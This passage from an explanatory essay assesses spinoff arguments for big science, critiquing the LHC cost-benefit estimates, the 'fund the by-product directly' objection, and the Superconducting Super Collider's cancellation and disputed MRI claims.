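| Papers by other scientists that build on LHC papers | 0.3 | 2% |

The training figure rests on the 11.8% salary gain, which the team derived mainly from current and former students' own estimates. About 62% of the spillover figure comes from free software rather than from suppliers. Physicists wrote ROOT to analyse data, and banks now use it too. They wrote GEANT4 to simulate particles passing through matter, and space agencies and medical researchers now use it.

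GEANT4 alone accounts for about €2.8 billion. The team identified about fifty research centres, space agencies and firms that routinely use it, and assumed that each would otherwise have had to pay to develop a similar program. They then subtracted whatever each had contributed to GEANT4. The total is eighty times the €35 million spent on developing GEANT4 by 2013. But these organisations would probably have shared the work or used an existing alternative, such as the radiation code from Los Alamos National Laboratory. If they had written one replacement together, nearly all of the €2.8 billion would disappear, along with nearly all of the LHC's €2.9 billion surplus. On the other hand, the team left out many hospitals that use GEANT4.

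They valued ROOT more modestly, at about €1,500 a year for each user outside particle physics, although some of those users could have switched to the free statistics program R. A later pilot study asked about 200 users how much time ROOT saved them. *Social Cost-Benefit Analysis of Research Infrastructures* (Florio, 2019) reports that this raised the estimate of ROOT's value from €714 million to between €1.7 and €2.1 billion.

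The rest of the spillover figure, about €2 billion, is suppliers' extra profit. The team multiplied CERN's high-technology orders by three, the ratio of extra sales to orders in the supplier surveys, and then by 13.1%, the average profit margin of similar companies. Each €1 million order therefore counts as a benefit of €393,000. Counting profit is much better than counting sales, but the team used profit before interest, tax and depreciation, and the wearing out of machinery is a real cost of producing the extra goods.

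Some of the estimates of cultural benefits are also generous. For the news coverage of the LHC's start in 2008 and the Higgs discovery in 2012, the team assumed an audience of about half a billion people, each spending two minutes on a story. If their time is valued at €17 an hour, one such story is worth about €280 million. Most of those people would otherwise have read or watched other news, so they gained only the difference in value between the two.

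Florio and colleagues charged the LHC with just 10% of CERN's spending on administration and technical staff. Their shorter paper, *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the Large Hadron Collider to 2025 and beyond* (2015), explains that CERN would have spent the other 90% anyway. They tested this assumption and found that the net present value stays positive until the LHC's share reaches 75%. But if CERN had kept most of its staff without the LHC, it would also have kept training students on other experiments, and the team did not deduct the value of that training from the benefits.

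### How 10,000 draws produced a 90% chance

Many of the inputs are uncertain, so the team gave 19 of them a range instead of a single value. For example, they let the number of trainees vary by 15% in either direction, the value of GEANT4 by 30%, and the suppliers' ratio of extra sales from 1.4 to 4.2. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which drew a random value for each input, usually favoring the middle of the range, and calculated the net present value 10,000 times. It was negative in fewer than 9% of the draws, hence the "around 90%" chance that benefits exceed costs.

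This probability reflects only the uncertainty that the team built into the ranges. They described no range for the 9.3% salary gain that makes up most of the training benefit. The draws did not allow for the possibility that able students would have earned more anyway, or that GEANT4's users could have shared a replacement.

The table below recalculates the team's net benefit with some of the benefits reduced. If ability explains half of the pay gap, the training benefit falls by about half.

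| Change to the benefits | Benefits (€ billion) | Net present value (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 | 2.9 |
| Training halved | 13.65 | 0.15 |
| Spillovers halved | 13.75 | 0.25 |
| Training and spillovers both halved | 11.0 | −2.5 |
| Public's willingness to pay left out | 13.2 | −0.3 |

Halving the estimated value of either of the two largest by-products almost eliminates the surplus. If the 10,000 results followed a bell curve, a 9% chance of a loss would imply a standard deviation of about €2.2 billion. With the same standard deviation and an average surplus of €0.15 billion, the chance that benefits exceed costs would fall from about 90% to a little over 50%.

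The last row matters most for the spinoff argument. Without any payment for the discoveries themselves, the LHC's other benefits come to slightly less than its cost, even on the team's own figures. A defender could fairly call it remarkable to recover 98% of a physics experiment's cost from its side effects, but that figure depends on accepting the training and software estimates in full.

### What people would pay for discovery

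Economists use surveys to estimate what people would pay for things that nobody sells, such as the survival of a rare species. Florio and colleagues surveyed 1,027 students in Milan, Exeter, Paris and A Coruña. The students read a one-page summary of the LHC's Wikipedia article, then said whether they would pay nothing, €0.50, €1 or €2 a year towards LHC research for 30 years. About 73% said they would pay something.

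The team used an average of about €1.37 a year, or €41 over 30 years, and applied it to 73% of adults with a degree in CERN's Member States, plus a further 21% for other countries. The total of €3.2 billion therefore represents just under 80 million people. The estimate is low in two respects, because the team assumed that everyone without a degree would pay nothing and offered no option above €2.

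The estimate of existence value is high in another respect, because the team discounted every other benefit but not this one. They multiplied the yearly payment by 30, on the grounds that existence value belongs to a single moment. If the payments had started in 2013 and been discounted at 3%, the total would have been about €2.1 billion.

A bigger problem is that the students did not actually have to pay, so agreeing to €2 may have expressed goodwill towards science in general. Critics of such surveys, including the economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, have long argued that people say they would pay about as much for one good cause as for several together. If so, the amounts people say they would pay for each worthy project could add up to more money than they have.

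Florio's team later tried a stricter design with about 1,000 French adults. Each person read a description of CERN, watched a short video and answered yes or no to paying a specific yearly tax for a new accelerator, then to paying a different amount. The team chose this referendum format because expert guidelines recommend it. Their statistical model estimated that people would pay an average of €4 a year, while the highest amounts people said they would pay averaged €13.50. French taxpayers paid CERN €2.70 each in 2017.

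Florio takes the €4 as evidence that the public values CERN at more than it pays. But the question was about a new accelerator, whereas the €2.70 pays for everything CERN does. The wording also favoured the new machine, because the description stated that "it will make discoveries on phenomena that cannot be explained today", which no physicist can promise.

### The High-Luminosity upgrade

CERN is upgrading the LHC to produce many more collisions. The CERN Council made completing the upgrade its highest medium-term priority when it updated Europe's particle physics strategy in May 2026, according to CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026).

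The Milan economists analysed the upgrade at the invitation of the group planning CERN's next collider. This time they compared upgrading the LHC with running it to the end of its life without the upgrade. In *LHC upgrade brings benefits beyond physics* (CERN Courier, 2018), they estimated the extra cost at about 2.9 billion Swiss francs and the return at 1.8 francs for each extra franc, which implies extra benefits of about 5.2 billion francs. The later journal article, *Projecting the socio-economic impact of a big science center* (Bastianin, Del Bo and colleagues, 2023), gives a 94% chance that the net present value is positive.

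The upgrade returns more per franc than the original LHC, probably because the tunnel and much of the machine already exist. Training still provides at least a third of the benefits, and industrial spillovers and software provide another 40%. If the extra benefits have the same mix, halving both categories would leave about 1.1 francs of benefits for each franc spent, so this result is more robust than the one for the original LHC.

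Its evidence on suppliers is also broader, drawing on company accounts and 28 case studies as well as surveys. However, according to Florio's slides, CERN published the 28 cases under the title "28 illustrative success stories", and successes alone cannot show what happened to a typical supplier.

### The Future Circular Collider

The electron–positron collider that CERN wants to build next is the first stage of the Future Circular Collider and would need a new tunnel 90.6 kilometres around. The economists expected it to bring the same kinds of benefit as the upgrade, on a bigger scale.

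The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) puts the collider's costs at about 20 billion francs and its benefits at about 24 billion. This gives a net present value of about 4 billion and a benefit-cost ratio of 1.20, about the same as for the LHC. Unlike the LHC analysis, it includes environmental effects. The report describes the ratio as positive "even under the most conservative and stringent conditions", but it would fall below one if benefits turned out more than a sixth smaller than forecast. The forecasts also extend far ahead, because the collider would not start until the late 2040s and the benefits include former students' pay for decades after that.

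*Early-Career Researchers' Perspective on Future Colliders* (2024) describes a workshop presentation of an earlier version of the study, which put the measurable benefits at 28.6 billion francs and the public-good value, estimated from surveys, at 570 billion. If the second figure is right, no plausible error in the estimates of costs, training or spillovers could make the collider a bad investment. The same would be true of almost any scientific project that the public likes, so the figure does little to help choose between them.

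The CERN Council prefers this collider but has not approved it. CERN says the decision will take into account public consultations in France and Switzerland. In *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, Canelli (2026) considers the scientific case clear but construction far from guaranteed.

Funding is the main obstacle. Swissinfo's *Le pari à 15 milliards du CERN dans un monde incertain* puts the price of the collider's first stage at 15 billion francs, half of which should come from Member States. CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, hopes the European Union will commit €3 billion in 2027, and private donors have pledged €860 million. About 4 billion francs is still missing. Germany, CERN's largest contributor, supports the collider in principle but objects to using the EU's long-term budget for it.

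Thomson is visiting European capitals to seek support, and his case includes by-products. In an interview with the *Financial Times*, he mentioned a boost to industry, the Web and the chance for members to develop high-temperature superconductors together, according to a Greek report, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *CERN* (2026). These superconductors could be useful in energy and medicine, but they would matter less to the electron–positron collider, which would use ordinary bending magnets, than to the proton collider that could follow it in the same tunnel.

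### Taxes, accidents and the evaluators' links to CERN

Taxes cost the economy more than the money they raise, because they discourage some work and investment. French official guidance on public projects has put this extra cost at 20 cents per euro raised, and American guidance has used 25 cents per dollar. Florio and colleagues left this cost out of their analysis of the LHC, arguing that analysts do not usually count it for international grants and that CERN built the LHC from its regular budget, loans and contributions from many countries. But taxpayers fund most of that regular budget.

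The team thought that the net present value would stay positive at typical rates, but the margin is small. With costs of €13.5 billion, the surplus shrinks to about €0.2 billion at the French rate and becomes a loss of about €0.5 billion at the American rate. The same correction would apply to any other publicly funded project, so it matters more for whether governments should spend the money at all than for which research they should fund.

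D'Adamo (2019), in *La Cost-Benefit Analysis delle grandi infrastrutture*, argues that the analysis neglects the risk of accidents, and proposes estimating it by analogy with nuclear power plants. Florio and colleagues left out major accidents because they considered them unpredictable. The analogy seems weak, since a collider has no nuclear fuel and its beam stops if the power fails. The LHC's worst accident so far, a helium leak in September 2008, damaged magnets and halted the machine for more than a year. The analysis presumably includes the repair costs, since it uses actual spending up to 2013. But it omits the cost of dismantling the LHC, which is harder to defend than leaving out accidents because someone will certainly have to pay it.

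Some of the evaluators also have links to CERN. Forte belongs to a university physics department and to INFN, the Italian nuclear physics institute, which takes part in the LHC's experiments. CERN staff supplied much of the data and helped classify the orders by technological difficulty. After the first analysis, CERN's collider planners invited the Milan team to do the second. The feasibility report lists Florio and two of his regular co-authors, Andrea Bastianin and Gelsomina Catalano, among its contributors.

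The European Investment Bank sponsored the 2016 analysis, two anonymous reviewers checked it, and the team published enough detail for others to redo the calculations and disagree. Outsiders would also have struggled to get the data without CERN's help. The team's links to CERN are therefore a less serious weakness than their reliance on people's own statements, which their later work with company accounts and team leaders only partly addresses.

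### Other uses of the money

A positive net present value does not show that the LHC was the best use of €13.5 billion. The 3% discount rate represents what society could have earned elsewhere, and the LHC's rate of return, 4.7%, exceeds it. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate a return of at least 140% for public research as a whole. The two returns are not strictly comparable, because the higher one includes the practical use of discoveries, whose value Florio and colleagues set to zero. But the gap is so wide that a government interested mainly in economic returns would want to know whether other research does better.

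Florio and colleagues do not claim to answer this. They say that governments should not fund science only for its measurable impact, and they want economists to apply the method to more facilities. Sirtori's consultancy colleagues have used the method on CNAO, the cancer treatment centre in Pavia. Nobody seems to have applied it to a programme of doctoral fellowships or free scientific software, though training and software together provide more than half of the LHC's estimated benefits.

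## The objection that one could fund the by-product directly

A government could pay for training and free software without building a collider. The same point applies to any programme that people defend by its side effects. Written out as an argument, the indirect-route objection is:

1. What people value in the programme is its by-product.
2. Money spent directly on the by-product would yield at least as much of it.
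3. So the by-product does not justify the programme.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Defenders of space exploration and particle physics deny one of the premises, or reply that governments would never spend the money directly on the by-products.

### Who made the objection

The physicist Alvin Weinberg ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which worked largely on nuclear energy. US government spending on research and development had grown from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962, and he thought that governments would soon have to choose between fields. Weinberg (1964), in *Criteria for scientific choice*, an article that had first appeared in a British journal the year before, proposed two sets of questions. Internal criteria ask whether a field is ready to make progress and whether its people are good. Specialists can answer those. External criteria ask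 why society should pay for the field at all:

- Technological merit is how much the research helps to reach a practical goal that society has already chosen.
- Scientific merit is how much it illuminates neighbouring sciences.
- Social merit is how much it serves human welfare and other values, including national prestige and international cooperation.

Weinberg knew that research in one field sometimes helps another by accident, an effect then called "fallout". He thought this was the exception, and that waiting for fallout from an entirely different field was an overrated way to solve a technical problem. He rated molecular biology very highly. He thought high-energy physics had excellent people and plenty to do, but he put its direct bearing on technology and welfare at "essentially nil". He listed some by-products, including very fast electronics, but still rated the field low because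 it took talented people who could have contributed more elsewhere.

In a sequel, reprinted with the first article in the anthology *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*, he argued that applied research belongs in the budget for whatever it is meant to achieve. If a government has $200 million a year to slow population growth in India, research on better contraceptives should compete for that money with handing out existing ones. By the same reasoning, lighter breathing gear for firefighters, which NASA helped to develop, should compete with other ways of protecting firefighters and should not be used as a reason to fund spacesuits.

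The sociologist Amitai Etzioni attacked the Moon programme in his 1964 book *The Moon-Doggle*. His complaints included mismanaged scientific manpower and economic waste, according to Kirkus Reviews. In *Obama's space*, Etzioni (2008) says he had predicted that the greatest benefits would come from satellites near the Earth, such as those that track the weather. That prediction has held up well, since much of the measured return on space spending comes from the intended use of satellites.

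Etzioni later proposed moving money from NASA to ocean research. In *Final Frontier vs. Fruitful Frontier*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he observes that people in charge of a costly project with an uncertain payoff often cite spinoffs to make it more appealing, especially if they can mention health. He then lists medical spinoffs of ocean research, including a breast cancer drug from a Japanese sponge. The same objection applies here, since someone who wants cancer drugs could fund cancer research directly. His case is stronger for fish farming, where the research he wants aims at producing food.

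*From Distant Planets to the Deep Blue Sea* (2009), a reply to an earlier version of his argument, urges scientists to support each other's fields instead of competing. That avoids the choice, but the budget is still limited. Weinberg had warned that if scientists refused to choose, congressional committees would choose for them.

Others have criticised military research on similar grounds. American policy long relied on defence spending to produce commercial technology as a by-product. *Beyond Spin-Off* (Alic et al., 1992) argued that this was no longer good enough and that the government should support commercial technology deliberately.

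### Physicists who rejected the argument for their own field

In *Two Open Letters* (1964), Victor Weisskopf and Weinberg debated how to rate high-energy physics. Weisskopf, then CERN's director-general, agreed with Weinberg's low opinion of the field's technological merit, asking only that nobody rule out applications in the distant future. He defended the physics itself rather than its by-products, arguing that protons and neutrons make up nearly all ordinary matter, so their structure cannot be remote from the rest of science.

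John Adams, who had led the building of a large accelerator at CERN, wanted people to stop thinking of the value of basic research as "fallout" in technology. He accepted that the fallout was real, and estimated that all the basic research ever done had cost about as much as one year's economic growth in the larger countries. But he thought such arguments were hard to use in planning future spending, however completely they justified past research. He preferred to fund basic research as part of scientific education.

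Physicists also had a practical reason to be careful. Weinberg feared that society would tire of paying for science if the promises made for big projects were not fulfilled. Alan Waterman, the first director of the US National Science Foundation, wondered whether advocates of free research would oversell it when funding became scarce.

The physicist Robert Wilson gave the best-known refusal to use the spinoff argument in April 1969, when he testified to Congress about the accelerator he wanted to build at what became Fermilab. According to the American Physical Society, some members doubted that such an expensive machine served the national interest. Senator John Pastore asked whether it had anything to do with the country's security, and Wilson said it did not. Pastore then asked whether it would help the United States compete with the Russians. In the transcript in Fermilab's *Some Words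 of Wilson*, Wilson said only that it might in the long run, through developing technology. Otherwise, he said, it belonged with good painting, sculpture and poetry, and had nothing to do directly with defending the country "except to make it worth defending".

Pastore supported the laboratory, according to WIST, a website that collects quotations, so he may have been inviting Wilson to claim a benefit that would win over other senators. The Nation's *What Price Moondust?* reports that Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, did claim such a benefit after Apollo 8, when he defended his agency's budget by saying that its technology would help win the next war.

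The objection doesn't apply to Wilson, because he asked for the money for the sake of the physics. But his answer leaves open how much the physics is worth. Weinberg had already compared science with the arts. He wrote that society supports artists and musicians on a small scale, and that he was happy for it to support science with no outside use in the same way, provided the science was good and cheap. Wilson's accelerator was too expensive to qualify.

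### When by-products change the decision

Many defenders say that by-products are a bonus on top of the main purpose. If they mean it, the objection fails as stated, because it assumes that people value the project for its by-products. The bonus can still affect the decision when the main purpose alone would not justify the cost but the two together would.

Let m be the value of the programme's main purpose for each dollar spent, and s the value of its by-products, counting only counterfactual credit. Let d be the value that a direct programme would produce for the same dollar. The indirect programme is the better choice only if:

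m + s > d

The indirect-route objection is the special case in which m is zero. The programme is then the better choice only if its by-products alone are worth more than d. The figures in this table are invented.

| m | s | d | m + s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | By-products tip the decision in the programme's favour |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | The direct programme wins despite the by-products |
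| 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | The programme would win without any by-products |

By-products change the decision only when m is below d by less than s, which in the table means an m between 0.8 and 1.2. Outside that range, a spinoff argument doesn't affect the decision, even if all its claims are true.

Florio and colleagues estimated that the LHC's training and technology benefits were worth €10.8 billion, against a cost of €13.5 billion, so s is about 0.80. The other benefits, which mostly reflect the public's interest in the discoveries, came to €5.6 billion, so m is about 0.41 and the total is 1.21. If the direct programme returned two euros per euro, the LHC would need an m of 1.2 to match it. These other benefits would then have to be worth about €16 billion, nearly three times the estimate.

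d is hard to estimate partly because it has to include the direct programme's own by-products, which critics and defenders of spinoff arguments both tend to forget. NIST, the US standards institute, explains in a report on research spillovers that the value of firms' research to society often exceeds what the firms earn from it. Medical research also trains people and produces unexpected results. If it did so at the same rate as particle physics, the by-products would cancel out and only the main purposes would be left to compare.

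Direct programmes also fail, which lowers d. Weinberg admitted that the United States had begun a large fusion programme in 1952 because people thought controlled fusion was much closer than it was. He also believed that a tenth of the spending on crewed spaceflight could, within 10 to 15 years, produce reactors that would meet humanity's energy needs for millions of years. More than sixty years later, only a handful of such reactors generate electricity. It is unfair to compare a collider's actual by-products with the hoped-for results of a direct programme.

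Some by-products also depend on the main purpose. Weinberg valued high-energy physics as a field in which nations could cooperate. Weisskopf agreed, but replied that the field could encourage cooperation only if people thought the research worth doing. Prestige and students' enthusiasm probably also depend on people valuing the research. For these by-products, s shrinks when m does, so they cannot justify a programme that few people value for itself.

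### Suspicious convergence

It is reasonable to presume that direct spending would yield at least as much, because people usually get more of something by aiming at it. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written about comparing good causes, warns against "suspicious convergence". In his example, an opera lover argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When his friend says she cares mainly about human welfare, he replies that giving to the opera is best for that too. He could be right, but it would be a remarkable coincidence, and he is more likely to be looking for reasons to fund something he loves. It would be a similar coincidence if the best way to study the Higgs boson were also the best way to improve medicine.

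The problem remains even when the two aims are linked. Suppose 100 research programmes are scored on how much they advance physics and how much they advance medicine. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.5, where 0 would mean no link and 1 a perfect one. The best programme for physics will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on physics but only about 1.25 on medicine. Around ten of the other programmes will do better on medicine.

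Lewis warns about claims that one option is best for two different aims. The warning does not show that a collider's medical by-products are worth little. A defender who says only that by-products close a small gap between m and d is not relying on such a coincidence.

*Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* goes further and argues that it need not be suspicious at all if the best ways to help people in the far future are also the best ways to help people now. Convergence does seem plausible when two aims depend on the same scarce resource. In 1954, doctors who wanted to treat tumours with protons needed a beam that only physicists had. But a defender of the spinoff argument has to identify a shared need like this, and it is not obvious what medicine and the next collider both need.

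### By-products that nobody could have ordered

A government cannot order something that nobody has thought of. Weinberg considered this the main difficulty with his criteria. He wrote that nobody could have guessed that Purcell and Bloch's detection of nuclear magnetic resonance would lead to a tool for working out chemical structures, or that Hahn and Strassmann's chemical experiments would lead to nuclear energy. The Web is a later example. MRI scanners did not exist when Wilson testified, so he could not have told Pastore that Fermilab would help create an industry for their wire.

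This reply shows that one cannot always compare a by-product with its direct equivalent, because there may have been no direct equivalent to describe at the time. It is a good argument for funding research without asking what it is for, but a much weaker one for any particular large project. Weinberg told Weisskopf that relativity had been a cheap discovery and that he had "no argument at all about cheap discoveries". His criteria applied only to research big enough to make serious demands on society's resources. A government that wants surprises can spread its money over thousands of small projects in different fields. To justify funding one collider instead, it would need evidence that colliders produce more surprises per dollar, and one invention like the Web in CERN's seventy years is not enough to show that.

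Waterman argued more broadly that governments would get the most practical benefit if they did not restrict basic research to areas expected to be important. He cited statistical evidence that most science eventually finds a practical use. If he was right, this is as much a reason to fund botany as particle physics.

Direct funding can also be broad. Weinberg noted that good applied laboratories spent part of their money on basic research related to their work, and he wanted governments to do the same. A health agency that followed his advice would fund a lot of biology and some chemistry and physics without knowing what it would find. It would not have funded the work that led to the Web, but it might well have funded the work that led to MRI.

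### Hard goals as a source of inventions

NASA's explanation of spinoffs relies on transferable experience. Haggerty (1977), writing for the agency, gave the example of someone who builds a better mousetrap and learns something that meets a need unrelated to mice. A stronger reply to the objection is that extreme goals force engineers to find solutions that no ordinary customer would commission. The Dustbuster is a good example, because nobody would have paid for Black & Decker's motor design program just to improve a vacuum cleaner.

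But useful goals can be just as hard. Weinberg's list of alternatives in the 1960s included using very large reactors to turn seawater into fresh water cheaply. Firms working on this would also have had to invent new materials and methods, and the project would have produced fresh water as well. The reply needs evidence that firms learn more per dollar from exotic goals than from difficult useful ones, and none of the studies of CERN's suppliers made that comparison.

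Pursuing hard goals also occupies highly qualified people, who are scarce. Weinberg objected to high-energy physics more for this reason than for its cost, and Goolsbee's later work on scientists' pay suggests that the concern was reasonable.

One advantage of programmes such as Apollo is that they will pay almost any price for performance. That made NASA a useful customer for the first chips, which few hospitals or factories would have bought. A government can also be the early customer for a product it wants for its own sake, as the United States was in 2020 when it ordered hundreds of millions of doses of COVID-19 vaccines before the trials had finished. But governments seldom do this on that scale without a war or an emergency, so at other times a space or physics programme may be the only customer willing to buy the early, expensive version.

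### Would anyone pay for the direct programme?

The last reply is that direct spending would be better but would not happen, because voters will pay for a Moon landing but not for the equivalent research grants. During the Apollo programme, The Harvard Crimson (1963), Harvard's student newspaper, mentioned speculation that NASA had to tie its budget requests to the Moon race to get them through Congress. The newspaper thought solar probes and orbiting laboratories would yield far more knowledge for the money, and that any valuable research within the Moon programme should be funded on its own merits.

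Voters were not very willing to pay for Apollo. Scoop's *Lunar Narratives* quotes the space historian Roger Launius, who found that throughout the 1960s most Americans did not think it was worth the cost, except in a poll at the time of the first landing in July 1969. Around the time of the Apollo 11 launch that month, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led about 500 protesters to Kennedy Space Center and told NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, that the money should go to the hungry, the sick and the homeless. Congress paid for Apollo mainly because of the Cold War.

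Congress has also funded research directly. It paid for graduate fellowships after Sputnik, and in recent years it has given the National Institutes of Health about twice as much as NASA. So the claim that only spectacular projects attract money is too strong.

One can plausibly make the weaker claim that money saved by cancelling one project would mostly not go to the best alternative. To add this to the comparison of m, s and d, suppose again that the best direct programme returns two euros per euro, and let p be the chance that the LHC's money would have reached it. Suppose also that taxpayers would otherwise have kept the money, with each euro worth one euro to them. The expected value of not building the LHC is then 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, per euro. The LHC's estimated 1.21 is higher if p is below about 21%.

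That threshold falls to about 2% if raising a euro in tax costs the economy €1.20, as French guidance has assumed. The political reply can therefore justify a programme only when the programme's return comfortably exceeds what taxpayers give up. The reply also suits a legislator with one vote better than a scientist advising on a research budget, because the scientist's advice may itself change p.

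Evidence about p is scarce because governments rarely cancel a large scientific project once construction has begun. The US Congress cancelled one, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993.

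## The cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider and the limits of spinoff claims

American physicists proposed the Superconducting Super Collider in 1983 as the world's most powerful particle accelerator. Congress approved construction in Texas in 1989 and cancelled the project in October 1993. By then it had cost the federal government $1.6 billion and Texas another $409 million, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994). Supporters had promised a long list of by-products, which other physicists disputed before Congress, so the record shows how well spinoff claims held up under hostile questioning.

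### A ring three times the size of the LHC

The Superconducting Super Collider would have sent two beams of protons in opposite directions around an 87-kilometre tunnel, using about 10,000 superconducting magnets to steer them. The beams would have collided at a total energy of 40 trillion electron volts, compared with 14 trillion in the LHC's design. Protons are made of smaller particles that share their energy, so only about a tenth of the total would have been available to create new particles.

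Physicists wanted the machine mainly to find out why particles have mass, and expected it to reveal the Higgs boson. James Cronin, who had won a Nobel Prize for work in particle physics, argued that the field could not progress further without it (Cronin 1986, in *The case for the super collider*).

The Reagan administration also wanted to show that America led the world in science. CERN had just beaten American laboratories to the discovery of two important particles. George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, offered to support the new collider if physicists gave up Isabelle, a smaller one in technical trouble at Brookhaven, and they agreed. Reagan endorsed the project in January 1987. More than half the states took steps to compete to host it, according to the historian Daniel Kevles (*Good-bye to the SSC*). Texas, which promised to contribute $1 billion, won in November 1988, just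 after George Bush, who called Texas home, was elected president.

The estimated cost rose almost every time somebody checked it.

| Date | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $2–3 billion | Rough figure from a physicists' summer meeting |
| 1986 | About $5 billion | Design report, including expected inflation |
| 1988 | $5.3 billion | Energy Department's first budget request |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion | Figure Congress accepted when it approved construction |
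| 1990 | $8.25 billion | Energy Department, after design changes |
| 1990 | $11.8 billion | The department's independent estimators, including related spending |
| 1993 | Almost $11 billion | After President Clinton proposed building it more slowly |

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had warned of cost overruns in *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider* (Webre, 1988). Of the four accelerators the Energy Department had built in the 1980s, two had roughly kept to budget and two had cost 64% and 122% more than planned, for an average overrun of 46%. Adding 46% to the 1988 request gives about $7.7 billion, which the official estimate passed within two years.

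The largest cost increase came from the design. In late 1989 the project's staff concluded that the collider might not produce collisions at the intended rate, and that reducing the risk would cost about $2 billion. Wolfgang Panofsky, who had founded Stanford's accelerator laboratory, suggested saving hundreds of millions by lowering the energy to 35 trillion electron volts. Almost everyone else wanted to keep 40 trillion to be sure of finding the Higgs boson. According to the physicist and historian Michael Riordan, they also worried that the closer the American machine came to the LHC's energy, the more likely Congress was to ask why the United States didn't simply join CERN (Riordan 2016, *A bridge too far*).

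### From 331 votes to 143

| Date | Chamber | For the collider | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 June 1989 | House | 331 | 92 |
| 2 May 1990 | House | 309 | 109 |
| 17 June 1992 | House | 181 | 232 |
| 24 June 1993 | House | 150 | 280 |
| 30 September 1993 | Senate | 57 | 42 |
| 19 October 1993 | House | 143 | 282 |

(Voteview's *Key Vote 101st Congress > House > Vote 108* gives the first result as 330 to 93.)

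The Senate also voted to keep the collider in August 1992, which saved it that year. In 1993 negotiators from the two chambers again put the full $640 million into a large energy and water bill, but the House rejected the bill and the negotiators gave in. Opposition came from both parties, and 85 of the collider's 150 supporters in June 1993 were Democrats, according to the American Institute of Physics's *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993).

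### What supporters promised

Leon Lederman, the director of Fermilab and one of the collider's main advocates, said that the best reason to build it was intellectual curiosity. But he and other supporters also gave practical reasons. In the 1989 House debate, supporters made "broad claims for its practical uses, particularly in medicine", according to The Scientist's *SSC Debate*. They said that one of the smaller accelerators feeding the ring would treat cancer patients with protons, and that better superconducting magnets would help to generate power and levitate trains. They also promised advances in computing. In 1993 Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, told the House that the history of particle physics showed "beyond a doubt" that the payoffs would be enormous.

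One of the odder claims about education came from the project's laboratory, which promoted an "Adopt a Magnet" module for young children as a benefit to music and physical education, among other subjects. Kent Jeffreys of the Competitive Enterprise Institute mocked the module in *Super Boondoggle*, a paper for the Cato Institute (Jeffreys 1992). Both institutes are free-market think tanks. He also raised the indirect-route objection, arguing that money for science education should go directly to science education.

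The most contested claim was about MRI. Lederman told the House Budget Committee that work on superconducting magnets for Fermilab and other accelerators had "enabled" hospitals to use MRI. W. Henson Moore, the deputy secretary of energy and a lawyer by training, went further and told a congressional committee that work on magnets for the Super Collider itself had made MRI possible.

### Who was right about MRI

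Moore was wrong, because Oxford Instruments had built a superconducting magnet for whole-body MRI in 1980, four years before the Energy Department started funding research for the collider. CBO counted roughly 2,000 MRI machines in place by 1988, before construction of the collider had begun.

Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of magnetic resonance, also challenged the broader claim, testifying in 1991 that neither MRI nor the superconducting magnet industry had come primarily from accelerators. In a letter to a Fermilab official, which became part of the record of a 1992 hearing, he wrote that MRI "would be alive and well today even if Fermilab had never existed". An MRI developer writing in Physics Today described MRI as having influenced the superconductivity industry instead. He wrote that Oxford had built his group's magnet to the group's own specifications, and that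 commercial interest in superconductivity grew once the scanner went into production.

Lederman and Bloembergen could both have been right, since Fermilab's wire orders probably made MRI available sooner without being essential to it. Their disagreement was about how many years Fermilab saved, and neither seems to have given Congress an estimate.

CBO, which has to be nonpartisan, repeated the strong version of the claim. It said building Fermilab's Tevatron had created the superconducting cable industry, which "permitted" MRI. Lederman is among those thanked for comments in the study's preface, though that doesn't show that he supplied the sentence. Once such a claim appears in an official study, a member of Congress has little reason to doubt it. Credit for MRI kept shifting afterwards. In 1993, Ralph Hall of Texas spoke wistfully of the collider as a way back to the strength of the 1950s,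 and by 2005 he was crediting MRI to NASA.

Even if Lederman was entirely right about the Tevatron's spinoffs, they were a poor guide to what the Super Collider would produce. Fermilab had been almost the only customer for superconducting wire in the 1970s, but by 1988 hospitals were buying MRI machines and manufacturers already knew how to make the wire.

### What the magnets would have done for industry

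CBO estimated how much the collider's orders could lower the price of superconducting magnets. Labour and other manufacturing costs made up about 27% of a magnet's price, so if companies learned to cut them by 20%, the price would fall by 5.4%. The superconducting cable made up about 30% of the price, and half of that was labour, research and other costs besides materials. Cutting that half by a further 20 to 40% would lower the price by another 3 to 6%. CBO concluded that magnets would become at most 10 to 15% cheaper, though its own figures add up to only about 8 to 11%. It did not expect the lower price to create many new uses for the magnets.

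The orders might even have harmed the industry. American companies made between 400 and 600 superconducting magnets a year, while the collider needed about 2,000 a year for five years and then almost none. CBO worried that the surge would drive away other customers and leave manufacturers with too few buyers for their enlarged capacity when it ended.

CBO also found that the collider was no more likely to advance computing than any other large customer, because its designers planned to use off-the-shelf computers. It added that the skills involved in making the magnets might not apply to the newly discovered superconductors that work at higher temperatures, because the magnets used conventional superconductors, which work only near absolute zero. CBO said that the project might produce several spinoffs, most of which nobody could predict, but that similar spending on other technology research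 might also bring substantial advances.

The proton treatment centre was the most specific medical promise. Loma Linda's hospital in California had its own proton accelerator by 1990, so doctors didn't need a collider to get one. After the cancellation, a committee advising Texas rejected finishing the machine for this purpose because it would be expensive and too far from established medical centres. Congress still provided money for a treatment facility at the site. In 1995 Joe Barton, the Republican who represented the area and had led the collider's defence in the House, proposed taking the money back, according to the Congressional Record. The centre seems never to have opened.

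### Rival physicists and their own spinoffs

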